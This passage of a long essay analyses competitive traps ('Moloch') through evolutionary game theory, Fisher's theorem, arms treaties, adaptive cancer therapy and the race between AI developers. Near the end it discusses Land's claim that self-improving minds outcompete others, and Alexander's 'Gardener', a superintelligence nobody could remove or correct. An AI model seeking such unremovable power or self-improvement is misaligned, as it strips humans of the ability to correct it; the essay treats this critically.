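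Supporters reply that customs can spread without daughter societies, because defeated people join the winners and other groups imitate the winners. Selection can act on customs whether or not someone designed them. Coercion, such as punishing deserters, is itself a custom that may help a group win. These replies make a good case that competition between groups spreads institutions, but they don't show that people evolved to sacrifice themselves for large groups of strangers, which is the claim Pinker mainly disputed.

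### The Goddess of Everything Else

Alexander's short story *The Goddess of Everything Else* (2015) is a more hopeful counterpart to *Meditations on Moloch*. In it, the Goddess of Cancer commands living things to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. Her rival, the Goddess of Everything Else, lets them keep multiplying but persuades cells to form bodies, and later people to form families and trade, because they multiply better together. Finally, humanity spreads across the stars, no longer driven to multiply.

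Most of the story agrees with Hamilton's rule, but the ending doesn't follow from the rule. People who no longer cared about multiplying would still make up a shrinking share of the population if anyone else did care.

Alexander's essay *Studies On Slack* makes a more careful argument about slack, meaning freedom from immediate competitive pressure. Alexander imagines animals that can evolve eyes only in several steps, each of which is a burden until the eye is complete. Under harsh competition, animals with partial eyes die out. With some slack, their lineage may survive long enough to evolve a complete eye and outcompete everyone else. The best results can come from mild competition within groups and strong competition between them. For example, a company might give its researchers five years to produce something useful while it competes fiercely with other companies.

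These levels can put different pressures on the same person. A comment on *Moloch and multi-level selection*, a reader's essay replying to Alexander, describes an employee whose company gives her slack by judging her over five years, but who needs this year's bonus to repay her loans.

Wilberg reached a similar position in 2026 by correcting his first model, in which cooperation could only decline. He added repeated meetings, networks, and freedom to choose partners, and in each version cooperation wins if *w* or *r* is high enough or *k* is low enough. Institutions can change these values. For example, public records of past behaviour help cooperators find each other, and making it easy to leave a bad partner limits what defectors can take. The new versions show only that cooperation can win, and whether a real population meets the condition still has to be measured. Wilberg also expects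 highly connected individuals to help cooperation spread, but the Spanish experiment did not find this effect.

One reader objected that assortment can't help if the benefits of cooperating are global, as with not building an AI that kills everyone. Wilberg replied that networks still matter somewhat in games with many players. *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* (Peña, Wu and colleagues, 2016) supports his claim for a large class of games, but in those games people interact with their neighbours rather than with everyone.

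The objection is right for a single lake. If 400 farms filter, every farm benefits from the same 400 filters, including the farms that pollute. So *r* is zero, and no benefit is large enough to satisfy Hamilton's rule. Farmers who filter could still keep some other benefit to themselves, perhaps by sharing equipment only with each other. Filtering would pay if being left out cost a polluter more than $299 a month. The extra benefit would change the payoffs, but everyone would still get the clean water.

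### When there are no rivals, or too many

Competition between groups can't protect cooperation in a single worldwide group. With only one group, the first term of the two-level Price equation is zero, and only the losses within the group remain. In a fuller version of Traulsen and Nowak's condition, *m* − 2 replaces *m*, so even two groups are too few. Bodies have defences against cancer partly because bodies without them left fewer descendants. A world government would not have been shaped by this kind of selection, and if it became corrupt, no less corrupt rival could replace it. It would have to depend on rules that people wrote and enforced.

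A different danger of having many rival groups is that the selection that made people generous to their own group could also have made them dangerous to outsiders. In Bowles's account, altruism spreads because altruistic groups kill or displace their neighbours. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Bowles (2007) simulated groups whose members could be altruistic or selfish, and tolerant or hostile towards outsiders. Neither altruism nor hostility would have survived alone in the simulations, but they did well together because the combination made wars more frequent.

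Groups can also become trapped in competition with each other. Two countries full of loyal, self-sacrificing citizens can still ruin each other in an arms race, and that loyalty may let them sustain it for longer. The more cooperative side doesn't always win, either. In *Moloch and multi-level selection*, Athens defeats Sparta because the Spartan generals can't agree on a plan. The Athenians then live in solidarity for a thousand years, until the much fiercer Macedonians overrun them.

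## Whether a blind selection process can be said to have goals

Selection can wipe out cooperation or spread it, depending on who meets whom, so it has no built-in bias towards selfishness. People still write as if it wanted something. Near the end of *Meditations on Moloch*, for example, Alexander writes that the current rulers of the universe, "Moloch, Gnon, whatever", want us dead, along with everything we value.

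A sentence like that could rest on any of three claims:

- Selection produces things that look designed.
- Selection makes some quantity, such as average fitness, as large as possible.
- Selection pursues a goal and gets back on course when something disturbs it.

It is easy to find things in nature that look designed, and people often take them as evidence of a goal.

### Things that look designed

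A rabbit's legs suit running and a fox's jaws suit tearing because rabbits and foxes with better ones left more young. But as Yudkowsky points out in *An Alien God* (2007), the apparent purposes conflict. Foxes look built to catch rabbits that look built to escape them, and it would be strange for a single designer to make both. His explanation is that there are as many "evolutions" as there are reproducing populations. Genes become more or less common among foxes, and separately among rabbits, without anyone weighing the foxes' interests against the rabbits'.

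Selection also involves no planning. In the human eye, the nerves run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole in the retina, which causes the blind spot. An engineer would put the nerves behind the cells, but selection can't easily do this because it would take several changes at once, and an animal with only some of them would be blind.

Animals also don't necessarily want whatever made their genes spread. Yudkowsky writes in *Thou Art Godshatter* that nobody had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century, and people happily use condoms.

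### Does average fitness always rise?

The best-known argument that selection maximises something is the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In its usual reading, a population's average fitness rises at a rate equal to its variance in fitness.

Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, shows when this is true. Let *x*ᵢ be the share of type *i*, *f*ᵢ its growth rate and *f̄* the average growth rate. In continuous time, the replicator equation makes each share change at the rate *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*). If the growth rates themselves are constant, the average changes at the rate

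Σ *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)*f*ᵢ = Var(*f*).

A variance is never negative, so the average never falls. For example, suppose half the bacteria in a dish grow by 3% an hour and half by 1%. The average is 2% and the variance is 0.0001, so the average at first rises by 0.01 percentage points an hour. As the faster type takes over, the average approaches 3% and the variance approaches zero.

In an evolutionary prisoner's dilemma, growth rates are not constant, because they depend on who else is around. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), if a share *x* of the population cooperates, a cooperator gets 3*x* on average and a defector gets 1 + 4*x*. The average for the whole population is

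*x* · 3*x* + (1 − *x*)(1 + 4*x*) = 1 + 3*x* − *x*².

This is 3 when everyone cooperates and 1 when nobody does, and it falls all the way as selection removes the cooperators.

Fisher's variance is still in the calculation, but a second term outweighs it. When growth rates can change, the average changes at the rate

Var(*f*) + Σ *x*ᵢ(d*f*ᵢ/d*t*).

With 90% cooperators, the variance is 0.32. This raises the average, because defectors have more offspring and are becoming more common. The other term, −0.53, lowers it, because everyone is meeting fewer cooperators. So the average falls at a rate of 0.21.

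George Price argued that Fisher meant only the part of the change in mean fitness equal to the variance. Frank (2009), in *Natural selection maximizes Fisher information*, follows Fisher in treating the rest as a change in the environment. The theorem then holds, but because the environment now includes the other members of the population, it no longer implies that anyone ends up better off. Baez proves a more modest version, in which the variance measures how fast the mix of types is changing, whether or not the change is an improvement.

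According to *Geometry of the Fitness Surface and Trajectory Dynamics of Replicator Systems* (Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina, 2026), a population's average fitness never falls if the two parties to every meeting get equal payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't meet this condition, because a cooperator who meets a defector gets 0 and the defector gets 5. Even a population that settles down may not reach the highest possible average fitness. In one of the paper's examples, three types of molecule each help the next to copy itself, and the population settles at an average fitness about 3% below the maximum.

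In rock-paper-scissors, there may be nothing for selection to maximise. Suppose three types beat each other in a circle, and a win adds as much fitness as a loss takes away. Average fitness is then zero whatever the mix, as *Rock-Paper-Scissors, Differential Games and Biological Diversity* (2017) notes. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, describe how the types' shares of the population move in a closed loop and never settle. If a win adds more than a loss takes away, the population instead spirals in towards a stable mix. If a win adds less, it spirals outwards, and each type in turn comes closer to taking over.

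*The rock-paper-scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (Sinervo and Lively, 1996) describes a version of this game among male lizards in California, which have one of three throat colours. Orange males take territory from blue males, blue males guard their mates against yellow males, and yellow males, which look like females, sneak past orange males. Each colour did well when the colour it beats was common, and the population went through roughly one full cycle between 1990 and 1995. Someone who visited in only one of those years could easily have concluded that selection was heading towards orange.

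### Does selection correct its course?

Selection could still have some other kind of goal even if average fitness falls. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an *optimising system* without mentioning minds. Such a system moves towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set, called the *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. One of Flint's examples is a computer program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still ends at 1.414. Billiard balls are not an optimising system, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest.

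The evolutionary prisoner's dilemma passes this test. Its target is a population without cooperators, and its basin is every population with any defectors. When the preacher in the earlier example raised cooperation to 90%, selection reversed the increase in four generations. Rock-paper-scissors with equal wins and losses fails, because a population pushed off its loop stays on a new one. Flint's satellite fails for the same reason, since a nudge leaves it in a different orbit.

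But a ball rolling into a valley also passes, and few people would say it has a goal. Flint compares the ball with a robot trying to get the ball to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the ball stops behind it, while a good robot lifts the ball over. Selection is usually more like the ball. It can reverse a disturbance, but it can't plan a route that makes things worse before they get better. A population may still get through the worse stage by luck or with enough slack, as in Alexander's example of the eye.

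Selection's lack of foresight can matter to a patient. Suppose a tumour has a billion cells, one in a million resists drug A, and, independently, one in a million resists drug B. If a doctor gives A first, about a thousand cells survive. They grow back into a billion, of which about a thousand also resist B, so the second drug fails too. If the doctor gives both drugs together, the chance that any cell resists both is only about one in a thousand. An opponent with foresight would have kept some doubly resistant cells in reserve, but a tumour can't prepare for a drug it has never been exposed to. The combination still fails if a single mutation protects against both drugs. Doctors have treated HIV with several drugs at once since the 1990s for much the same reason.

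The robot's target is also easier to change. Altering a few bits of its memory could make it push the ball uphill, whereas sending the ball somewhere else without the robot would require reshaping the valley. Selection, like the valley, has no memory to edit, so changing where it leads means changing which individuals survive.

### When it helps to treat something as an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we should judge talk of goals largely by how well it predicts. We can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from its function, or by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Dennett called this last method the *intentional stance*. We can predict a chess program's moves very well by assuming that it is trying to win, but predicting them from the currents in its chips is hopeless.

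*Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) applies a similar standard to biology. "The heart is for pumping blood" is much shorter than a full explanation in terms of fluids and muscle, and is enough for many purposes. Thinking about goals can also suggest hypotheses to test, but it can hide what is happening. Biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve the queen, when in fact the workers collectively control her.

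Peter Godfrey-Smith called the habit of seeing agents everywhere in evolution "Darwinian paranoia". Veit's *Agential thinking* reports Dennett's complaint that Godfrey-Smith supported the charge with neither good examples nor an extended argument. The bees are a fairly good example of the habit.

According to Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha distinguishes treating the products of selection as agents from treating selection itself as one. He thinks it is often reasonable to say that a cactus grows spines to protect itself, but that describing selection as an agent often leads to confusion. He also finds no general proof that selection maximises fitness, so anyone who says that a particular trait is the best possible needs evidence about that trait.

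Even a product of selection can be said to have goals only if it has what Okasha calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal. Some flowering plants lack this unity because genes in their mitochondria stop them from making pollen, which helps those genes spread but does nothing for the plant. Wilson objects that hardly any organism has complete unity of purpose, since many carry genes that spread at the expense of the rest, so he prefers to treat unity as a matter of degree. That seems right, and it makes the condition more useful, because we can then distinguish a cactus, which has a great deal of unity, from the population of Alexander's island, which has very little.

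We can predict quite well what the rats will do by treating each one as if it were trying to leave as many young as possible. If we treated the whole population as an agent, we would wrongly expect it to ration the nuts. Similarly, an industry that behaved as a single agent would keep its prices high, like a cartel, but Alexander's garment makers undercut each other.

Alexander treats Moloch as an agent to show how little it resembles one, but even this can make selection seem hostile to what we value, when it is indifferent. If making art put no one at a competitive disadvantage, selection would leave art alone, but a hostile agent would destroy it anyway. Indifference can still have terrible results. Yudkowsky's example is old elephants, which starve when their last teeth wear out. A painless death would neither help nor hinder the spread of their genes, so selection does not favor it.

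### Land's view of capital

The English philosopher Nick Land thinks capital has a direction of its own. In *Machinic Desire* (1993), he describes the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence, which has to build itself out of its enemy's resources. He argues more plainly in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) that commerce pays for industry, industry creates more to sell, and the two drive each other in a runaway process.

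The case for treating a market as an agent is stronger than the case for treating a tumour as one, because markets contain people who plan. If a government blocks one source of profit, firms look for another, so a market can get past barriers that would stop a rolling ball. A market can also recover from enormous disturbances. West Germany and Japan lost much of their capital in the Second World War, but by 1956 both produced more per person than they had before the war.

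But the foresight belongs to people and firms, whose aims conflict. Each garment maker wants its rivals' customers, while workers and shoppers want other things. We would also expect the recovery after the war if people simply wanted to be richer. In the Soviet Union, the state suppressed most private capital, which did not return on a large scale for about sixty years. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a study of Land's philosophy, likewise credits him with following real tendencies of capitalism but doubts that capital is as detached from human beings as he believes.

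Land also argues against the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. This argument doesn't require capital to be an agent. In *Against Orthogonality*, a post that *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes, he starts from a premise his opponents accept, that nearly any goal is easier to achieve for a mind that preserves itself, gathers resources and becomes more capable. Land thinks these three aims are the only real purposes, and that an intelligence devoted to improving itself will beat one that serves anything else.

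The obvious reply to Land is that a mind could improve itself for the sake of something else. One that wanted paperclips could gather resources first and make the paperclips later, and until then it would compete just as well as the mind Land describes. Land could answer that if the competition never ends, the mind never gets to make them. This is a serious point, and Alexander largely shares the fear behind it. But it is an argument about selection, so it holds only if there are rivals, goals persist or get copied, and pursuing anything besides self-improvement is a real disadvantage. If one party defeated all its rivals, it could pursue any goal it liked.

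Alexander and Land disagree more sharply about what to do. Gnon, which is named beside Moloch in the passage about wanting us dead, is Land's reversed abbreviation of "Nature or Nature's God". Land wanted a term that would let believers and atheists agree that reality punishes some ways of living, whoever or whatever is responsible. Gnon needn't be a person any more than Moloch is. As Alexander summarizes him, Land advises conforming to natural law because societies that ignore it decline.

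Alexander replies that conforming protects a society only temporarily. A society that gives up whatever makes it weaker today will have to give up something else tomorrow, and surviving once does not protect it from later selection. Success also doesn't make a practice good. Some wasps, for example, reproduce very successfully by paralysing caterpillars for their young to eat alive. Even if Land is right about what will win, people could still have good reason to try to stop it.

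### What one can safely say

Wilberg defends a weaker claim than Land's. In *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas*, he suggests, partly to answer Richard Ngo's objection to treating Moloch as a cause, that a force makes cooperators decline as literally as gravity makes an object fall. The comparison is helpful up to a point, since both follow from an equation and neither requires a mind. But unlike gravity, selection can reverse direction when the payoffs change or cooperators start to meet each other more often.

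It is safer to write "selection favours X here" than "Moloch wants X", but the writer has to specify the population, the trait and the environment. For Alexander's garment makers, one could write, "Among firms whose customers look only at the price, selection favours low wages." Anyone can check that claim by comparing how long high-wage and low-wage firms survive. It also raises the question of what would happen if customers could see the wages.

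Describing selection without mentioning the environment can hide a way to help. Among bowel cancer cells exposed to panitumumab, selection favours *KRAS* mutations. Siravegna and colleagues (2015) followed patients after they stopped taking drugs of this kind and found that cells with the mutations became rarer. Some of those patients later responded to the same kind of drug again.

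## Choosing a remedy that fits the mechanism

A break from treatment can make a bowel cancer drug work again, because the resistant cells lose their advantage while the drug is gone. If the King of the Lake stopped threatening the fish farmers for a year, they would switch off their filters, so a break from enforcement would not help the lake. For each mechanism, the table lists remedies that suit it and one that often disappoints.

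| Mechanism | Remedies that act on it | Often disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Assurance that the others will cooperate: talking, a common starting date, verification | Heavy penalties, which cost money and may be unnecessary |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Repeated dealings, or a penalty for defecting that is larger than both T − R and P − S | Promises with nothing behind them |
| Chicken | A rule on who yields | Appeals to both sides to be reasonable |
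| Rank contest | Caps on effort, taxes on effort, smaller prizes | Equal help for every contestant |
| Selection | Changing what gets copied, who can enter or who meets whom | Persuading the present members once |
| Malthusian growth | Limiting the growth of numbers | More resources |

### Promises, penalties and rules on who yields

The same remedy can work in one game and do little in another. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, had students play three games for ten rounds each, with a new partner every round. In some sessions, one player in each pair could first send a non-binding message about what she intended to do.

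| Game | T | R | P | S | What the figures count | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 55 | 70 | 55 | 10 | Pairs who made the same choice | 51% | 84% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 80 | 70 | 40 | 10 | Players who cooperated | 22% | 40% |
| Chicken | 80 | 70 | 40 | 50 | Pairs in which exactly one yielded | 48% | 53% |

In this stag hunt, a player who plans to defect gets 55 whatever her partner does, so she gains nothing by lying, and her partner can believe a promise to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector gets 80 instead of 40 if her partner trusts her, so she would promise to cooperate whatever she planned. Even a partner who believed her would do better to defect. In chicken, both players would like to announce that they will stand firm, whether or not they mean it.

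Promises still had some effect in the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because some people dislike breaking their word. In other sessions, one player in each pair saw what the other had done in the previous round, and this raised cooperation as much as promises did. In the stag hunt, seeing the other player's last move helped less than messages did. Bracht and Feltovich found that in a trust game, where an investor has to rely on someone else to share the proceeds, seeing that person's past behaviour raised cooperation substantially, while promises had little effect.

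A penalty changes the payoffs. In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains a player 10 points against a cooperator (T − R) and 30 against a defector (P − S), so a fine of more than 30 points for defecting makes cooperation the better choice whatever the partner does. With a fine of 20, cooperating earns more against a cooperator (70 instead of 60) but less against a defector (10 instead of 20), which makes the game a stag hunt with a trust threshold of 1/2. A government that can't impose a large fine may therefore succeed with a small one and good inspections. Promises would be less reliable than inspections here, since a player who means to defect still gains 40 points if her partner believes her promise to cooperate.

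Repeated play can replace the fine. If the same two players kept meeting, cooperation would be an equilibrium whenever the chance of another round was above 1/4. The students changed partners every round, so this did not apply to them.

In chicken, the players need a rule that everyone can see. If a coin toss decides who should yield and who should stand firm, each player averages 65 points, compared with 60 in the equilibrium where each yields half the time. Neither gains by disobeying, since the player who should yield would get 40 instead of 50 and the other would get 70 instead of 80. Traffic lights work like this, and most drivers obey them without a police officer at the junction. A rule that always favoured the same side would also be an equilibrium, but the other side would have a reason to fight for a different rule.

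### Caps, taxes and smaller prizes

In Tullock's contest, two rivals for a $100 prize spend $25 each and expect to come out $25 ahead. Three remedies reduce the spending in different ways:

- A cap of $10 leaves each rival with the same even chance and an expected gain of $40.
- A 100% tax on spending halves the effort, but each rival still pays $25, half of it to the government. The rivals gain only if the money comes back to them.
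- Halving the prize halves the spending. If the other $50 goes to the rivals in equal shares, each expects to gain $37.50.

A cap on spending is best for the contestants, but it works only if someone can see what they spend. When the rivals are unequal, a cap can also increase total spending, as Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale showed for lobbying in 1998. This can happen because a rich lobbyist can no longer outbid everyone else, so poorer ones who would otherwise have given up stay in the contest.

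British elections are an encouraging case. In 1883 Parliament limited what candidates could spend. Their total spending fell from about £1.7 million in the 1880 election to about £1.0 million in 1885, even though the number of voters had nearly doubled. The same law also increased the penalties for bribery, so the limits alone don't explain the fall.

Limits on working hours are harder to judge, because shorter hours can also mean lower pay. Daniel Hamermesh, Daiji Kawaguchi and Jungmin Lee (2017) studied Japan and South Korea, which made employers pay overtime rates after fewer hours a week. Life satisfaction seems to have risen among the workers most likely to be affected. We would expect this if people had been working long hours partly to keep up with each other, as the law firm associates were. But workers could also have become more satisfied for other reasons, such as a better bargain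 with their employers.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned battleships they could not easily afford. In February 1922 they signed a treaty with France and Italy that stopped nearly all battleship building for ten years and limited the size of each battle fleet. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The Americans had to scrap 30 ships, built or planned, the British 23 and the Japanese 17. The treaty was a sensible remedy for a rank contest because it fixed the ranking and cut everyone's costs. It also needed little verification, since battleships take years to build and are hard to hide.

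The powers largely kept to the limits on battleships until the mid-1930s. But the treaty set no limit on the number of warships below 10,000 tons with guns of up to eight inches, and navies began competing to build cruisers of almost exactly that size. *An analysis of the Washington naval agreements* (Craft, 2000) found that the United States, Britain and Japan saved money at first, but that the savings soon shrank as they developed more advanced weapons. In 1930 the three countries agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well. Japan then withdrew from the system, and the 1922 treaty expired at the end of 1936.

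The treaty may not have caused even the early savings. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that the treaty mostly ratified cuts governments had already chosen. He writes for an American think tank that is generally sceptical of arms control. Congress and Parliament were already cutting naval budgets, and Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, wanted an excuse to drop a building plan his country could not afford.

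Some of Costlow's own evidence supports the opposite view. The Japanese navy had insisted on 70% of the American tonnage but settled for 60%. Its leaders explained to Katō that if the conference failed, a much more intense race would follow, and Japan could not match American shipyards. They evidently expected the treaty to change what everyone built.

Costlow is more persuasive about the 1930s. Britain and the United States were slow to rearm, partly because they hoped for further agreements, and by 1941 Japanese planners saw a reason to attack before the two countries caught up. A cap works well while all the rivals want to stop. If one of them changes its mind, the others need to notice quickly and be willing to abandon the cap.

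### When newcomers never signed

A pledge can fail even if everyone who makes it keeps it. Suppose a hundred garment firms pay $10 an hour and sign a binding agreement never to pay less. If no other firm can enter the trade, wages stay at $10.

Suppose one newcomer, who has signed nothing, pays $8. As in the earlier example, 20% of the firms that pay well and 10% of the others go bankrupt each year, and new firms copy the survivors. The ratio of low-wage to high-wage firms grows by an eighth every year. On average, half the industry pays $8 after 39 years and 99% does after 78, although no signer broke the agreement. A minimum wage would prevent this because it also binds newcomers, unless shops can import cheaper clothes from somewhere without one.

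Controlling entry is one way to redirect selection, and changing what gets copied is another. For example, if customers paid more for clothes from firms that pay good wages, those firms would survive more often and new founders would imitate them. Raising assortment, so that cooperators mostly deal with each other, can also work.

### Adaptive cancer therapy

Doctors usually give cancer drugs at the highest dose the patient can tolerate. If every cell is sensitive, this can cure the disease. But if some cells are resistant, the drug kills their competitors and leaves them with all the space and nutrients. Adaptive therapy stops the drug while many sensitive cells are still alive. Resistance usually puts a cell at some disadvantage, so without the drug the sensitive cells should outgrow the resistant ones and hold them back until the next round of treatment.

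Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, tried this on 17 men with advanced prostate cancer. They measured PSA, a protein in the blood that roughly tracks the size of the tumour. Each man stopped taking abiraterone when his PSA had fallen by more than half and started again when it returned to its original level. The comparison group was 16 men at the same hospital who took the drug continuously.

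| | Adaptive | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Median time until the cancer progressed | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |

On average, the men on adaptive therapy took no drug for 46% of their time in the trial. These are large differences, but the men were not randomly assigned to the groups. Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, had objected to an earlier report on the first 11 patients because the groups might have differed in blood measures that predict survival. The later paper shows that the groups were similar in age, PSA and tumour grade, but this answers only part of the objection, which a randomised trial would settle.

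Taking breaks from treatment isn't enough. In an earlier trial of a different hormone treatment for prostate cancer, men took the drug for eight months before their first break and did no better than men who took it continuously. Zhang and colleagues think that eight months of treatment killed nearly all the sensitive cells, so too few were left to compete with the resistant ones.

Adaptive therapy can also do harm if the cells aren't competing. *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy in non-small cell lung cancer* (Pressley, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on mice with lung tumours. Untreated mice lived 52 days on average, mice on adaptive therapy 127 days, and mice on continuous treatment 221 days. In four of the five untreated mice, the tumour's growth showed no sign of slowing as it got larger. If the cells weren't yet crowding each other, keeping sensitive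 cells alive left the mice with more cancer without holding the resistant cells back.

Doctors may be able to check for this during treatment. *Adaptive therapy and its challenges* (Wu, Strobl and Scott, 2026) suggests using tumour DNA in the blood to track resistant cells separately from other tumour cells. If the resistant cells keep spreading during breaks in treatment, the doctor should reconsider the plan. Two trials in patients with melanoma are now using such tests to guide adaptive therapy.

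### Limiting numbers

On Alexander's island, a limit on births would do the rats more lasting good than extra food, provided that it covered every sect.

People can limit births without compulsion. Chinese women had nearly six children on average in 1970 and fewer than three by 1979, before the one-child policy began. The government was already pressing couples to marry later and have fewer children, so the decline was not entirely voluntary. But fertility has fallen similarly in many other countries without a legal limit, as incomes and schooling rose.

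Temporary relief can still be worth having. England's population recovered so slowly from the plagues that several generations would have lived better in the meantime.

### Do ordinary remedies fail against selection?

Wilberg argues, in a follow-up to his first essay on Moloch, that two standard remedies for a prisoner's dilemma fail in the evolutionary version. Encouraging people to be more altruistic fails because cooperators decline from any starting point. Changing the payoffs fails unless they change for the whole population, which he thinks is about as unrealistic as converting everybody to altruism. A treaty between two countries, or better governance at a single company, would leave the rest of the system as it was.

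He is right about a single burst of persuasion, as the example of the preacher showed. But schools, churches and parents teach every new generation. With the same payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), selection reduces cooperators from half the population to a third in one generation. If teachers then convert a quarter of the defectors, cooperators are back to half, and teachers can keep them there indefinitely by doing the same in every generation.

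Wilberg's claim about payoffs is too strong. Selection depends on average payoffs, so a remedy can work if it covers enough of the meetings. Suppose everyone has 100 offspring plus those from the game, and a court can take 4 from anyone who defects within its jurisdiction. Defecting gains at most 2, so cooperators do better if the court covers more than half of all meetings. If it covers less than a quarter, defectors still take over. Between a quarter and a half, the population settles at a mix of cooperators and defectors.

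So a small reform can fail completely, and a larger one can succeed without covering everything. Wilberg concedes that payoffs vary across society, and he sensibly recommends reforms that help cooperative organisations grow and that others will want to copy. Other companies will copy one that makes more money by treating its workers well, but a company that loses money by doing so needs protection.

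### The Gardener

Alexander's remedy is the Gardener, a superintelligent machine in charge of everything. It could end every strategic trap by making and enforcing rules. It could end arms races, because no rival would be left to arm against, and it could decide which practices get copied. It would end Malthusian growth only if it controlled how many people or digital minds came into existence, an especially intrusive power. It could not give everyone the best house, though it could limit what people sacrifice to get it.

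Alexander wants a Gardener for the whole universe because a smaller garden would still have to compete with its neighbours. That competition is a serious problem for arms races and for selection among societies. It matters much less for a lake, a profession or a village irrigation system, where people like Ostrom's farmers can make their own rules without governing anyone else. Even a worldwide trap may need only a worldwide rule, such as the minimum tax, rather than a single authority over everything.

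The obvious objection to putting one person in charge is the risk of tyranny. Alexander accepts that the person could be a Stalin, and he calls the choice between tyranny and a lack of coordination "a really hard problem". He still describes a monarch as someone outside the competition, with no incentives to distort his decisions.

Several readers replied that no real monarch is in that position. A king needs generals, officials and tax collectors, and he has to keep them loyal or lose his throne. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two thirds of them, while popular uprisings removed about a tenth. A ruler who knows this has good reason to spend public money on his supporters, even if he would rather spend it on something else.

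A machine might not need supporters, so it could escape the objection about incentives. But that independence makes the danger of tyranny worse. A bad king eventually dies, and his dependence on other people gives them some power over him. Nobody could remove a permanent Gardener that was stronger than everyone else combined, and if its builders had made a mistake about human values, nothing outside it could correct the mistake. The proposal therefore depends on the builders getting those values right before they hand over control, whereas a less complete remedy would let people correct mistakes later.

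### When a case mixes mechanisms

The Pacific halibut fishery off British Columbia had several problems at once. In 1979 the Canadian government stopped the number of boats from growing by limiting the fishery to 435 licences. A limit on the total catch protected the fish. But the boats still raced each other for shares of that catch, and owners bought faster boats and more gear. The fleet caught its limit so quickly that the season shrank from 65 days in 1980 to 6 days in 1990. In 1991 the government gave each boat its own share of the catch. The race stopped, and the season lengthened to more than 200 days.

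The order made sense because, if the government had handed out individual shares while anyone could still join, every newcomer would have meant smaller shares for the rest or more fishing than the stock could bear. In general, the first remedy should address whatever would undo the others. That usually means controlling growth and entry, then changing the payoffs, and then helping people to coordinate on a date or a rule. In an emergency, a temporary cap can come first, since a collapsed fishery may not recover in time for a better plan.

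Some signs suggest that a remedy doesn't fit:

- People trust each other's promises and defect anyway. They don't lack assurance, so the payoffs have to change.
- Every original member keeps the agreement, but the average still gets worse. Newcomers are probably replacing the members, as in the garment trade.
- Spending falls on whatever the rule covers and rises on something else, as it did with cruisers. The prize is still worth the same effort.
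- Aid brings relief for a few years, and then there are more people or firms sharing it and each is as poor as before.
- Cooperation continues after the inspectors have gone home and everyone knows it. The parties may be in a stag hunt, in which case the penalties were probably larger than they needed to be.

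## Worked case: the race between AI developers

Anyone who wants to slow the race between AI developers has to choose among the same remedies. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their companies went on building more powerful systems. The companies may have been in a prisoner's dilemma, or in a stag hunt in which nobody trusted the others to stop. Their leaders may also have thought that racing was worth the risk.

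States, chiefly the United States and China, are in a race of their own, and the five questions get somewhat different answers for them.

| Question | Companies | States |
|---|---|---|
| Does someone choose, and do beliefs about the others matter? | Yes. Some executives say they would slow down if their rivals did. | Yes. Each government worries about what the other is building. |
| What is the order of the payoffs? | Disputed | Disputed |
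| Does the reward depend on rank? | Partly. The leader attracts customers, but better AI also enlarges the market. | More than for companies, because military security depends on relative strength. |
| Would the outcome arise if nobody changed behaviour? | Only slowly. Investors may favour fast developers, but there are few firms to select from. | Hardly. States rarely disappear, though voters can replace a government. |
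| Would it arise if all were identical and multiplied when there was a surplus? | No. Very few can afford to enter. | No |

Both races therefore come mainly from choice, and the dispute is about the second question. The remedies differ too, because a government can bind every company in its territory, but nobody can bind the United States and China. A government that wants to win its own race also has a reason not to restrict its companies.

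### The case for racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an early model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, showed how a race could make AI less safe. Each team has some level of capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and the less safety it chose, the more likely a disaster is. The danger grows with the number of teams and with how much each hates another team winning. It also grows if the teams know each other's capabilities, because a team that is slightly behind can then see that cutting safety would put it ahead.

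People who want their country to race are more afraid of losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out four assumptions behind this view before arguing against it:

- Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best people at every kind of thinking, is possible soon.
- Whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else.
- A country's security depends on who that is.
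- A rival is already racing or soon will be.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that in this race "the free world's very survival will be at stake". That year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project.

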